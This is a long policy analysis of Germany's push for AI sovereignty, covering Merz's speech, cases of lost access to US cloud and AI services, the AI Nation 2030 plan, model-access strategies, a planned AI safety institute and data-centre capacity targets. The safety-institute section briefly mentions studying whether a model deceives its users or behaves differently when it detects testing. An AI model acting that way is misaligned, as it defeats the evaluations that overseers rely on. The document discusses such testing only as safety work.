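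The word "competence" helps to explain why importing AI differs from importing most other things. A German factory that buys a Japanese machine tool can keep using it if the maker goes bankrupt or the two governments fall out. A company that rents a frontier model is more like a firm whose staff all come from one temp agency. The agency can recall them all on the same morning, and by then the firm may have forgotten how to do the work itself.

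### Getting rich on other people's technology

Countries without control over AI will, almost by definition, rely on those that have it, but they can still prosper by using other people's inventions well. Stanciuc reports that Merz's own government has promised to catch up with the Netherlands and Denmark. Neither country got ahead in digitalisation by building its own frontier models, and their companies and public offices run largely on American software.

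The German economic research institute Ifo found that Germany is not ready to benefit fully from the AI boom. Stanciuc lists its reasons: a relatively small high-tech sector, weak digital public services, a shortage of skills and too much paper. A German frontier model would enlarge the high-tech sector a little but would not fix the other three problems. So if Merz cared only about prosperity in the next few years, he would do better to spend the money on training and public offices.

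However, the countries that use imported technology best have also started to worry about depending on it. In 2025 Denmark's digital ministry began replacing Microsoft's office software while President Trump was demanding Greenland. The same year, the Dutch parliament called on its government to rely less on American cloud companies. Both countries have grown richer by using American technology and now have more to lose if it stops working.

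Another objection is that the United States also depends on Europe, because its chip designers need ASML and Zeiss. This probably makes Washington careful. But the United States could hurt Europe faster than Europe could hurt it. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, while a chip factory can run for months or longer on the machines it already has. And the Dutch government, not the German one, decides whether ASML may export.

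Dependence on foreign suppliers can limit a government even if they never cut it off. Merz's government hesitated over a digital tax in 2025 partly because of how Washington might react. It was probably at least as worried about tariffs on German cars as about cloud services, so having its own AI would have removed only part of that worry.

### Four cases of lost access

There are enough documented disputes to show that Merz's worry is realistic, though they differ a lot:

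| When | Who lost access, and to what | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ukraine, to commercial satellite images that it received through a US government programme | Washington paused its support for Ukraine | Access returned within days |
| Spring 2025 | Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, to his Microsoft email account | US sanctions against him | Khan moved to a Swiss email provider |
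| July 2025 | Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, to Microsoft's email and office services | EU sanctions | Nayara went to court, and Microsoft soon restored the services |
| June 2026 | All customers, to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A US order barring foreign nationals from using them | By November, Anthropic had a newer version of Fable on the market |

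German politicians mention the Khan case most often, and they tend to simplify it. Trump imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025 because the court had issued arrest warrants against Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his account. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court as a whole and had been in touch with it throughout the process that ended with Khan's disconnection. So one person lost one account, and it remains somewhat unclear who made the final decision. The court took the incident seriously enough that later that year it chose openDesk, the German open-source office software that parts of the Chancellery also use.

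The Nayara case is less well known in Germany and rather awkward for Europeans. Microsoft cut off a company in India because of EU sanctions, so European governments have used the same kind of power that worries Merz, even if they did not specifically ask Microsoft to do this.

Sanctions and sudden changes in war policy pose little threat to an ordinary German company. The order of June 2026 is far more relevant, because it applied to foreigners from friendly and hostile countries alike, regardless of what they had done.

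A supplier can also limit access on its own initiative. When Anthropic presented its model for finding software vulnerabilities in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, most of them American, because attackers could have misused the model. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that a private company in San Francisco decided which European banks and authorities could check their systems with the best available tool.

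American companies have tried to reassure their European customers. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise has some value, but a lawsuit can take months, and Microsoft would have to obey the order in the meantime unless a judge put it on hold.

### A hospital group without its American supplier

Suppose a German hospital group treats 200,000 inpatients a year. It uses an American frontier model to suggest billing codes and to draft discharge letters, which tell the patient's own doctor what the hospital found and did. Its radiology software comes from a European company but sends text to the same American model. The group keeps patient records on its own servers, but its email and staff logins run through an American cloud company.

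One Monday, a new US order bars foreign customers from the model. The group discharges about 550 patients a day. If the model had been saving 15 minutes per letter, doctors now need an extra 137 hours a day, or about 17 eight-hour shifts across all its hospitals. Some patients go home later, which keeps beds occupied for longer, and the group sends its invoices late. This is expensive and annoying, but few patients are in danger, as long as the group has not cut the jobs of the people who used to do this work.

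The disruption is much worse if the order also covers the cloud company. The records are still on the group's own servers, but staff may be unable to open them because the American service checks their passwords. After a cyberattack disabled its computer systems in September 2020, the university hospital in Düsseldorf stopped taking emergency patients for almost two weeks.

How long the trouble lasts depends mostly on what the group did beforehand. These are rough estimates:

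| What stops | Fallback | Time to recover if prepared | Time to recover if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts of letters and billing codes | An open-weight model on a German server | A few days | Several months |
| AI functions in the radiology software | The maker switches to another model, and may need new approval for it as a medical device | Weeks | Many months |
| Staff logins and email | A second login system on the group's own servers | Hours | Weeks |

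The group could lose everything in the table even if it met all the strict conditions under which German law lets hospitals process patient data in a cloud. These include limits on where the data may be and a security certificate based on the C5 catalogue.

For the letters, preparation is quite cheap. One server with eight AI chips costs perhaps €300,000 to €500,000 and could probably handle 550 letters a day. The group does not need the world's best model for this, but it would have to test an open-weight model on a few thousand old letters, connect it to its software and run it now and then to make sure it still works.

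But if the group waits to rent a server until it needs one, it will be competing with thousands of other German companies that Monday, and they would quickly use up the country's spare computing capacity. This is a much stronger argument for building more German data centres under German or European control than for building a German frontier model. Such a model would help the hospital only if it were already connected to the group's software, and an open-weight model could do the same job.

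### Does a country have to lead?

"We must, we want to become *Spitzenreiter*," Merz said, as dpa reported in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Shake Hands mit Maschine* (2026). In football reports, the word means the club at the top of the table. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, he also said that Germany can be sovereign only if it is a *Spitzenreiter*.

If Merz's sentence is taken literally, the third place that the government was aiming for in August would not count. He may have meant the leading group more loosely, in which case only a close third would qualify. But that reading requires a cutoff, such as how many months behind the best models Germany can be and still be sovereign, and he does not seem to have given one.

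The Zentrum asks how the claim about leaders fits with Merz's other demand, that Germany be able to steer technologies independently along the whole value chain. A country can control much of its technology without leading in any of it. The International Criminal Court, for example, gained more control over its office software by moving to openDesk, which is not considered the most powerful office package. The United States leads in AI models but does not control the whole value chain, because it cannot manufacture enough of the chips for them without TSMC.

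Open-weight models are the most important counterexample, since a company keeps its copy no matter who leads in AI. But it has no right to the next version. If developers in China and elsewhere stopped publishing their models, German users could keep using the ones they had but would fall behind. The hospital group, for example, could still write discharge letters with its old copy in two years.

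Merz is nearly right about cyber defence and some military uses, where an old model is not good enough against an opponent with a new one. Germany might need access to the best models, or ones close to them, for these purposes.

Merz could also defend his claim by pointing to bargaining power. A country that leads in something others need is harder to bully, and Germany already has a little of this power because Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. But Zeiss became indispensable in a narrow speciality, without Germany leading in chips generally. This defence therefore supports the advice the economy ministry's commission gave in April, which was to concentrate on fields where German industry is strong, rather than a race to build the largest general model.

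### From hardware to software

Suppose Germany had everything Merz wants by 2030 except its own chips: a German frontier model, four times the computing capacity and a German cloud company to run it all. Operators would still buy most of their processors from Nvidia, along with much of the equipment that connects them and the software for programming them. They could switch to AMD or Google, but both are also American and also rely on TSMC to make most of their AI chips. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with European partners, but it will make older types of chips, mainly for cars and industrial equipment.

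The US government has already come close to rationing these chips within the EU. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that gave ten EU countries, including Germany, largely unrestricted access to American AI chips and set limits for the other 17. Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May, shortly before companies would have had to comply. Had the rule taken effect, the limits could have constrained a joint European project with a large site in Poland or Austria.

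Dependence on chips is less urgent than dependence on rented models because installed chips keep working. If German operators replaced their chips after five years and had bought them at an even pace, they would lose about a fifth of their capacity per year if deliveries stopped completely. They could reduce the loss by running old chips for longer. It therefore makes sense for Germany to deal with models and cloud services first and accept its dependence on Nvidia for now, although Merz's phrase about the whole chain does not suggest this order.

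Merz acknowledged that the goal would require an enormous technological and organisational effort and, according to Veto, extensive modernisation of the state and the economy. He also wants it done faster, but the fastest way to get more AI in Germany is to buy it from Americans.

Beckedahl (2026), in *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, made a harsher version of this criticism two weeks before the speech. He called €300 million for Nvidia's graphics cards a gift to a guest, and argued that Nvidia's investments in German start-ups would tie them to its own products. He noted that the €16 billion Amazon had promised to invest in Germany next year was almost what it had spent there each year in recent years. He concluded that the government was giving up on digital sovereignty. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus*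 (2026), which he co-wrote, likewise finds little left of the goal Merz had announced a year earlier.

"Giving up" goes too far, because a German company that buys Nvidia chips owns them and can run any model on them. But Beckedahl is right that a start-up with Nvidia as an investor and supplier will find it hard to switch. His comparison with Amazon's earlier spending is a useful warning against treating every investment pledge as new capacity. He would rather see the government enforce its laws against the market power of large digital companies. That would cost little, but it would not produce any European chips.

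### People at the centre

In the other half of the speech, which had a quite different tone, Merz said that people and their dignity must remain at the centre of politics, that Germany should shape the change in line with its values, and that AI is *Gesellschaftspolitik*, meaning policy about how a society lives together. Kerl writes for the CDU that the country is now in the middle of an epochal change, no longer just facing one. Leisegang reports that Merz wanted politicians to respond to the change calmly, with their values in mind and at the pace of human life.

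The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie was pleasantly surprised by this, and suspected that Merz's speechwriter had read "Magnifica humanitas", Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI. The guess is plausible, since Merz is a Catholic and leads a Christian Democratic party, but the Zentrum cites no sentence that the two texts share. The emphasis on human dignity could also have come from the German constitution, whose first article declares it inviolable.

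The Zentrum thinks politicians should take more seriously the Pope's warning that small, very influential groups can steer information and consumption, influence democratic processes and turn the economy to their own advantage. The Zentrum calls these groups Big Tech, but the warning would apply just as well to a powerful German company. If the Schwarz Group or SAP became as dominant in German AI as Microsoft is in office software, Germany would depend less on the United States, but power would be just as concentrated.

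#### Like-minded partners

Merz described the partners he wants with the English expression "like-minded" and named Canada and France. The task force also plans to work more closely with both countries to strengthen alternatives to the large AI models, according to dpa's report in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung.

A French or Canadian supplier is still a third party, so Merz evidently accepts some kinds of dependence, which is reasonable. France is bound by the same EU law as Germany, and it is hard to imagine the French government cutting off a hospital in Hanover. Canada is outside the EU and depends heavily on trade with the United States, so the US government could put more pressure on it, but having suppliers in both countries is safer than having them in only one.

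The partners would help Germany much more with models than with chips. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but both companies use Nvidia's processors and have Nvidia as an investor.

#### Can politics keep a human pace and speed up?

Merz rejected haste at any price, according to dpa's report in the Rhein-Zeitung, but called for more speed on the same day. These positions are compatible if they concern different things. For example, the government can approve a data centre in one year instead of three and still give schools plenty of time to decide whether children should use AI for their homework.

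Building AI faster conflicts with putting people first when it means asking people less. The best example is the government's support for looser EU rules on training AI with personal data. Leisegang argues that weaker data protection would mainly benefit the American and Chinese companies that Merz wants to become independent of, at the expense of the people he wants to put at the centre. It is still unproven that those companies would benefit most, but the conflict with putting people first is real. Leisegang also complains that Merz did not explain how his hopes for automation fit with that goal.

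Wildberger said at the summit that Germany would make its comeback only if it embraced AI. He also rejected Elon Musk's prediction of a world without paid work. He told dpa that he did not want such a world and that no law of nature made it inevitable, because people can shape the process. But a company that adopts AI as quickly as possible may not give its office staff enough time to learn another job.

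Germany can set its own pace for schools, public offices and, to some extent, workplaces, but it has much less influence on how fast American and Chinese laboratories develop new models. Yet when leading American laboratories called for a slowdown in September, Merz's government opposed one for Europe. That decision is hard to reconcile with politics at the pace of human life, unless the government believes Europe must catch up before it can slow down.

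## The plan to make Germany an AI nation by 2030

Merz explained why Germany should have its own AI and left his ministries to work out how. Their AI Nation report contains 18 key measures, a long list of targets for 2030 and a strategy for obtaining the best AI models, but no new money.

Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, an article for the public-sector newspaper Behörden Spiegel, calls the plan the task force's first joint roadmap and sees its main purpose as getting AI into wide use. Politico, reporting from its own copy on the day of the summit, focused more on the gaps. It found many key details missing, including the funding, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Германии разработали амбициозный план по развитию ИИ, пишет Politico* (2026), a summary by a Russian state news agency. Politico also reported that the measures imply no funding decisions. Grams found the same on page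 10, so relying on a second-hand source is not much of a problem here. The trade newspaper ZfK later summed up the plan as 18 measures with no stated cost.

### The measures, field by field

In July the Chancellery planned five working groups, but there were six in the end. The one on skilled people was apparently added later. Grams IT reports that the National Security Council, where the chancellor and senior ministers deal with security, had ordered the work. That may be why a mostly economic plan also covers AI safety.

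The table groups the most discussed plans by Hesse's five fields and omits some of the 18 measures. Several departments share responsibility for most of these subjects, so the table lists the ministries that normally handle them.

| Field | What the plan includes | Ministries normally responsible | Before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in business and administration | Platform Industry 4.0; data spaces; smaller funding programmes | Economy Ministry for companies, Digital Ministry for public offices | Reiche had relaunched the platform in July |
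| Infrastructure | Data centre strategy; AI gigafactory; joint European subsidy projects; a wider choice of chip suppliers | Digital Ministry, and the Economy Ministry for chips | Already planned, and the gigafactory tender was open |
| Access to advanced models | A strategy with four tracks; partnerships with other countries | Digital and research ministries | France and Canada were already partners; the written strategy is new |
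| Skilled people | Easier immigration; training specialists and keeping them in Germany | Interior, labour and research ministries | The coalition had promised easier immigration in 2025 |
| Safety and participation | AI safety institute; applying EU cybersecurity laws | Digital and interior ministries | The National Security Council had decided on the institute by June |

In a data space, companies exchange data under common rules without handing everything to one owner. The car industry already has one, Catena-X, which manufacturers and suppliers can use to trace parts. The joint subsidy projects, known as IPCEIs, let several EU governments support a new technology with more money than state aid rules normally permit. The Commission has to approve each project, which has often taken more than a year, so a new one might not pay out anything before 2028.

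Easier immigration would help companies that wait months for a visa after finding a specialist abroad. It would probably do less to attract the few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model, since most of them could get a visa almost anywhere and choose their employer by pay, colleagues and access to chips.

The timing of the federal budget makes the lack of money more serious. The cabinet normally adopts its draft in the summer, and the Bundestag passes it in late autumn. A measure that misses the 2027 budget would get no new money until January 2028, fourteen months after the summit and close to the end of the ministries' own period for setting the course. Until then, ministries can use only what they already have, which favours existing programmes.

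### What is new in the targets

Most of the main targets have a predecessor, as a comparison with earlier documents shows:

| Target for 2030 | What the government had said before |
|---|---|
| At least a tenth of economic output based on AI | The same, in 2025 and again in May 2026 |
| AI in use at 80% of large companies and 55% of small and medium-sized ones | About half of manufacturers using AI in their core processes |
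| 90% of federal authorities using at least one AI application in regular work | Not among the main targets of May |
| 80% of the population using AI in everyday life | Not among the main targets of May |
| Four times the AI data centre capacity of 2025 | Four times the capacity for AI and high-performance computing together |
| German participation in at least three European frontier AI laboratories | At least three such laboratories in Europe by 2028 |

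The target for economic output comes from the High-Tech Agenda of 2025. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts funded by the research ministry, listed it as a central benchmark in its progress report for 2024 and 2025. The ministries have announced the target at least three times.

Two of the new targets are easier to meet than the old ones. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's summary, the target in the May roadmap required manufacturers to use AI in their core processes, such as planning production or checking quality. The new target counts any use, so a joinery that uses a chatbot only to write payment reminders could qualify. The deadline for the laboratory target is now two years later. That target now also requires German participation, but a minority stake in a laboratory in Paris might be enough.

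The target for federal authorities is even easier to meet. Kipitz, the federal IT centre's portal for AI tools, and the Agentic AI Hub, a project for AI agents in public offices, were both already running in March (Bundesregierung). An authority whose staff regularly summarise documents in Kipitz would presumably meet the target without changing anything else. A better indicator would be how long applicants wait for a decision.

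Grams counted 46 indicators in the report's tables and complains that some have no target value. Those indicators can still show trends, but they don't define what would count as failure.

### The dual strategy on four tracks

The part of the plan on advanced models has the most new content. The ministries divide the government's dual strategy into four tracks, which the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie lists. One track covers using foreign frontier models now, and the other three cover developing alternatives.

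#### "Sovereign" access to foreign frontier models

The ministries want "sovereign" access to the most capable models in the world, so in practice Germany would keep buying from American developers. The Zentrum thinks that mainly the framing changes. But there are several ways to buy a model, and they leave the customer with very different amounts of control:

| Form of access | Who runs the model | What a US order could stop |
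|---|---|---|
| Subscription to the developer's own service | The developer | Everything, on the same day |
| Rented from a US cloud company's data centre in Europe | The cloud company | Everything, on the same day |
| Rented from a German company that operates American cloud software | The German company | Updates and support at once, and perhaps the right to use the model |
| A copy on isolated hardware at the customer's site | The customer or a contractor | Updates and support at once, and perhaps the right to use the model |

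Both of the more independent forms have already been planned or ordered in Germany. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", a service for public authorities that was to start in 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos would operate it on Microsoft's cloud technology. The same year, the German armed forces' IT company ordered a Google cloud that runs without any connection to Google's own network. Google offers its Gemini models for clouds of that type.

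A good contract protects the customer against ordinary commercial trouble. The state could insist on a year's notice before the developer retires a version, a ceiling on price rises, and help with moving to another supplier. It could also ask the developer to deposit a copy of the model with a trustee, who would release it if the service stopped, as companies often do with business software. A frontier developer would probably refuse, because a leaked copy would give away the whole product. No clause would help much if Washington ordered the developer to stop the service. Contracts normally excuse a supplier that stops because its government told it to, and even if a German court awarded damages two years later, the authority would have been without the model in the meantime.

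How fast a cutoff takes effect depends on where the model runs and who has the administrator's password. A German operator with a complete copy could physically keep running the model until the hardware wore out, unless the software needs a regular licence check from the United States. That requirement may matter more than where the servers are, so a buyer should test for it before signing by disconnecting the system for a month.

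American export rules can still apply to American technology after it has left the country. US law could therefore forbid a German operator to use a working copy it already has. German law would allow the use, but a company like SAP, which earns a large part of its revenue in the United States, would almost certainly obey the US rules. The EU's blocking statute has forbidden European companies to comply with certain US sanctions since 1996, but most large European companies still left Iran when the United States renewed its sanctions in 2018. An agreement between the German and US governments would be more useful, although a later US president could withdraw from it.

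None of these forms gives Germany full sovereignty, but the better ones give it time to switch to another model. A sensible test is whether access would last longer than the customer needs to switch. An authority that needs six weeks could rely on a copy that runs for three months after the last contact with the developer, but not on a subscription.

The track could also fail without any dispute between governments. Developers may offer isolated customers only older versions, or limit their newest models to a small group, as Anthropic did in April. Germany would then have secure access, but not to the world's best models, which the track is meant to provide.

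#### European models as a fallback

The ministries also want capable models from European companies and "value partners", countries with similar political values, to fall back on if the American ones become unavailable. But the better the access to American models, the fewer customers European developers will have, and they can't stay in business if customers need them only in an emergency.

Germany has solved a similar problem with electricity. Grid operators pay some old power stations to stay on standby, although they rarely run. The state could likewise pay a European developer to keep an AI model ready, but models become outdated much faster than power stations, and a model that nobody had improved for two years would be a poor replacement.

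It would be better to keep the fallback in regular use. Suppose a federal authority sends a million requests a month to an American model. It could require its software supplier to support two models and send 100,000 of those requests to a European one. Each month the staff would see whether the European model's answers were worse, and by how much. Its developer would have revenue and a demanding customer, and the connection would already be working if the authority had to switch.

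The track fails if the European models fall so far behind that staff refuse to use them, or if the operators lack the chips to take over the other 900,000 requests. A foreign company could also buy the developer. The Economy Ministry can block such purchases in AI under German law, if the government is willing to disappoint the investors.

#### Specialised models for industry

The ministries want models that do one kind of job very well and learn from German companies' industrial data, such as vibration readings, machine settings and repair records. Grams, who harshly criticizes most of the plan, thinks this is a good idea.

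Predicting machine failures works best when companies combine their data. A factory with 200 presses might have ten serious bearing failures a year, which is too few to teach a model what the hours before a failure look like. A hundred such factories would have a thousand. The model can be small because it only has to read sensor data. The manufacturer can run it on a computer next to the machine.

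Companies have been slow to share machine data because it can show a competitor how busy a factory is. The EU's Data Act also gives the customer who uses a connected machine a right to its data, and the manufacturer needs the customer's agreement to use it. A German press maker may therefore need the consent of a car plant in Mexico or a can factory in Ohio to use its "exclusive" data, at least where it has promised customers the same terms worldwide.

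General models may also catch up with specialised ones. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained its own language model on decades of financial documents. Within months, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special financial training, did better on several financial tasks. The comparison applies only partly to German industry, because vibration readings are neither text nor public, unlike many financial reports. This suggests that Germany should start with sensor data and physical processes, and be wary of paying for a special German model for contracts or tax law.

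If the specialised model is only an American model with extra training, its owner still depends on the American developer. Using an open-weight model as the base avoids this.

#### New kinds of AI and chips

The most ambitious track is research on alternative designs for AI and for the chips it runs on. If a new design needed a hundredth of the computing power, the American lead in data centres would matter much less. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz recommended this kind of leapfrogging instead of the race for ever larger models, but the ministries want to pursue both.

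Researchers in Heidelberg and Dresden have worked for years on neuromorphic chips, which imitate how nerve cells exchange short signals and can save a lot of energy. The Stuttgart company Q.ANT makes processors that calculate with light. So far, both kinds of chip are useful for particular tasks, and nobody has trained a frontier model on them.

Germany could gain little from the research even if it succeeds. In the 1990s in Munich, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed LSTM, a design for neural networks that retain information from earlier parts of a text or recording. About twenty years later, Google and Apple were using it for translation and speech recognition on hundreds of millions of phones. Anyone can use a published idea for free, and the companies with the most chips can test it fastest. To keep an advantage, German developers would need something hard to copy, such as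 a manufacturing process, or enough capital to turn the idea into a product within a year or so.

The 2030 deadline also makes the least sense for this track, because a new chip design often takes three or four years to go from first drawings to mass production, and most never get there. A government that wants results before the next election will be tempted to cut this track first.

The Zentrum expects the funding to show how serious the government is about the three European tracks. It fears that they could only make the existing dependence feel less bad. The American track needs hardly any public investment, because authorities and companies will buy the models anyway. If all the tracks get equal attention but no money, the dual strategy will consist mostly of the American track.

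### The state as anchor customer

The state as anchor customer, which was the commission's first recommendation in April, could help with this even without a large subsidy.

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre or a model but has no customers yet, so banks consider lending to it risky. Public authorities add up what they will need and sign a multi-year contract before the company builds anything. With that contract, the company gets a cheaper loan, builds, and sells the rest of its capacity to private customers. If all goes well, the authorities have paid only for something they needed anyway.

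NASA did this for SpaceX in 2008, when it signed a $1.6 billion contract for cargo flights to the International Space Station, a year and a half before the company's Falcon 9 rocket first flew. SpaceX used the income to develop its business and later won most of the world's commercial launches.

Germany has a less successful example in De-Mail, a system for legally secure email that the government created by law in 2011. Federal authorities had to be reachable through it, but this did not guarantee that the state would buy enough of the service to keep a supplier in business. The state also had no influence on whether citizens liked the product. They found it complicated and hardly used it, and Deutsche Telekom, one of the main providers, closed its service in 2022.

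If the federal government bought AI assistants for 200,000 employees at €20 each a month, the supplier would receive €48 million a year. By ATHENE's estimate, that would pay for training one inexpensive base model, but not for staff, running costs or failed attempts. Two million users across the whole public sector would bring in €480 million a year, which could support a serious European developer, though hardly one that competes with OpenAI on every task.

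The states and local authorities matter most because they employ the great majority of Germany's public staff, including teachers, police officers and people in citizens' offices. The federal ministries' targets do not bind the states and local authorities, even though the ministries admit that they cannot reach those targets unless every level of government contributes. The federal government could offer a framework contract that towns could join without running their own tenders. This would cost little and might do more for European suppliers than several of the funding programmes.

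An anchor customer can also do harm, because a supplier with a guaranteed buyer has less reason to improve, and ten years is a very long contract in AI. The state could limit the damage by committing to spend a set sum rather than to buy a particular product, and by comparing suppliers again every two years. It would also have to follow EU procurement law, which requires open tenders for large contracts and bars ministries from choosing a company because it is German.

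### The AI safety institute

An AI safety institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and reports its findings to the government. Britain set up the first one in 2023. Its staff test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers.

Bitkom had pressed for a German version. Euro Security's *Germany's AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026) says the aim is to give the government its own technical basis for security decisions, so that it understands what modern AI can do and recognises risks early. German officials now mostly have to rely on what developers publish or allied governments tell them.

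Bitkom (2026) wants the cabinet to set up the institute as a limited company owned by the federal government and attached to the Digital Ministry. The Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries would be involved, but one department would clearly be in charge. Bitkom also asks for a law that would give the institute access to classified information and exempt it from the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a budget rule that prevents publicly funded organisations from paying their staff better than comparable federal employees.

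The exemption matters because normal federal pay for a senior specialist reaches at most roughly €100,000 a year, and an American laboratory can offer several times that. Without higher pay, the institute would probably hire capable people straight from university and lose them after two years.

The AI Nation report confirms the plan to expand the institute on behalf of all the ministries, which the Zentrum accepts as new. But the Zentrum worries that the result will be a name and a few posts pooled on paper at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the existing cybersecurity authority. The BSI has useful security clearances, laboratories and experience with attackers, but it was not set up to study whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

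The institute could buy access to models already on the market, as long as the US government permits it, but it would need the developer's consent to test a model before release. Germany has less to offer developers in return than the United States or Britain, so it may have more success working with the British institute and the EU's AI Office. The AI Office has legal powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. Bitkom also wants the German institute to contribute to international standards and shared safety tests, which would give other institutes a reason to cooperate with it.

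The institute is one of the few measures with an obvious early test. It will be a working body if, by the end of 2027, it has a director, its own budget and a published evaluation of a frontier model.

### Quarterly meetings

Hesse reports that state secretaries will represent the ministries at the task force's quarterly meetings, and that the monitoring is meant to allow changes where necessary.

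State secretaries are the right people to resolve many disputes between ministries. If the environment and economy ministries disagree about cooling water for data centres, their state secretaries can settle it in an afternoon. Disputes over money or a minister's own plans still have to go to the cabinet or the chancellor.

Much of what the state secretaries are supposed to monitor changes too slowly for quarterly meetings. The Federal Statistical Office asks companies about AI once a year, so three meetings out of four will have no new official figure on adoption. The state secretaries would do better to check whether bills have gone to the Bundestag, tenders have opened and contracts have been signed on time. For the slower targets, the government could publish a value for each year up to 2030, so that a shortfall would be visible in the year it occurs.

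The power to make changes also carries a risk, because the easiest change to a target that is out of reach is to lower it. The government had already lowered its start-up goal between May and November with little public explanation. Publishing the minutes, or at least a short table after each meeting, would make it harder to lower targets quietly.

### The Zentrum's criticism and the government's answer

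The Zentrum titled its analysis of the plan "More report than real strategy". It says the ministries took many of the measures from old coalition agreements and digital strategies and relabelled them as AI policy. It finds that the new measures so far lack financial or regulatory substance. It thinks the plan disappoints business as much as civil society.

The table of measures above mostly supports the charge of relabelling, but the charge is a little unfair to the task force, because the Chancellery had originally asked it to take stock of what the ministries were already doing. The ministries invited the criticism by presenting the list as the response to an emergency. Existing measures can still be good ones, and finishing the data centre strategy would be more useful than adding a nineteenth measure.

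The criticism about money is stronger. Only the Bundestag can approve spending, and a report by state secretaries must not anticipate its decision, but the ministries could still have estimated costs. For example, they could have written that a measure would need €200 million by 2029 and that they would ask for the sum in the next budget. Without such figures, the Bundestag can't tell which of the 18 measures the government would keep if it could afford only six.

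The Zentrum finds it by far most puzzling that the plan barely mentions EU law. It asks what the government wants to do with the Cloud and AI Development Act, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large digital platforms). These laws could support the plan at little cost to the budget. For instance, strict rules on switching between cloud providers would make the European fallback far more practical.

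Recommendations on the website of T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, call for the government to consistently enforce rules that make fair competition possible, such as the Digital Markets Act and antitrust law, and to simplify rules with other protective purposes, such as the GDPR and the AI Act. Telekom competes with American cloud companies and would benefit from both, but the recommendations are at least a position that the ministries could have accepted or rejected. Perhaps the ministries left EU law out of the plan because they had not agreed among themselves, or did not want to reveal their position while negotiations in Brussels continued.

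The Zentrum's weakest point is its objection to a target year that falls after the parliamentary term ends. The EU has set many digital targets for 2030, and building a data centre can easily take longer than the rest of the term. Yearly targets would largely solve the problem.

The Zentrum's complaint that the measures contain little about society deserves more attention. The ministries made "AI and society" one of the plan's six dimensions, but the measures are mainly industrial policy. The target of having 80% of the population use AI in everyday life is a poor substitute for participation. It would also count people who have no choice, such as someone who has to use an insurance company's chatbot because nobody answers the phone.

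Wildberger and his ministry do not seem to have answered these points individually. The closest thing to a reply is the headline of Menzel's article, which translates as "Not a report, a work order". The ministries have not yet settled who will pay for the work.

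## Whether the computing, money and adoption match the goal

Germany wants to quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030. The forecasters behind the government's figures expected roughly that much growth anyway.

It comes from the national data centre strategy, which the cabinet adopted on 18 March 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026) takes 2025 as the base year and relies on estimates by the Borderstep Institute, a research organisation. The figures are for the electrical power available to computing equipment:

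| | 2025, Borderstep's estimate | 2030, Borderstep's forecast | 2030, government target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 2,980 megawatts | 5,000 megawatts | about 6,000 megawatts |
| AI and high-performance computing | just under 500 megawatts | about 2,000 megawatts | about 2,000 megawatts |

The target for all data centres is the harder one to meet, because it is a fifth above the forecast and the last doubling took Germany most of the fifteen years before 2025.

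The consulting firm Deloitte put Germany's AI capacity in 2025 at 1,600 megawatts, counting every data centre that could in principle run AI. Four times that would be 6,400 megawatts, more than the government wants for all data centres together, so Borderstep's figure has to be the base. Measuring Deloitte's figure against the 2,000-megawatt goal would wrongly suggest that Germany is already four-fifths of the way there.

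### Megawatts or computing power

In the Bundesregierung's *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026), ministers told the Left Party that they had deliberately chosen to measure success by electrical power because it is the usual international measure and the easiest to compare. Politicians often describe the target differently. For example, in a Bundestag speech published by the Bundesregierung, the Digital Ministry promised four times the *Rechenleistung*, or computing power.

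The official target of quadrupling megawatts is harder to meet than the popular version, which is to quadruple computing power. If new chips do four times as much computing per watt as old ones, an operator could quadruple computing power just by replacing the chips, without a new grid connection. Quadrupling the megawatts takes new buildings and power lines, and yields far more computing.

The government's computing target for 2030 is still low compared with what Germany may need. *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025) sets out scenarios for 2028 in which 2,000 megawatts is enough to use AI in some areas, but using it everywhere takes 3,400. Training German frontier models would take another 2,500 megawatts, which is more than the 2030 target. Better chips will reduce these numbers somewhat, and a German laboratory could train its models elsewhere in Europe.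 Even so, the government's goal of building a frontier model and its computing target do not obviously fit together.

The government does not plan to measure its progress in numbers until the end of the parliamentary term, around the start of 2029, well after the task force's eighteen months are over. It has no full list of the data centres that companies are planning or building, and it keeps some of what it knows confidential to protect business secrets.

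### A worked example: Germany's share of the world's computing

Fourfold growth in five years is about 32% a year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a data analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

If the world's total capacity grew at that rate, 2.5-fold a year, for five years from the end of 2025, it would be about 98 times as large. If Germany's only quadrupled over the same period, its share would fall to 4/98, or about 4%, of what it is today. Fox and colleagues put Germany's share at just under 2% in 2025, so it would end up below 0.1%. If the world's capacity grew 1.5-fold a year instead, it would be 7.6 times as large, and Germany would keep about half its share.

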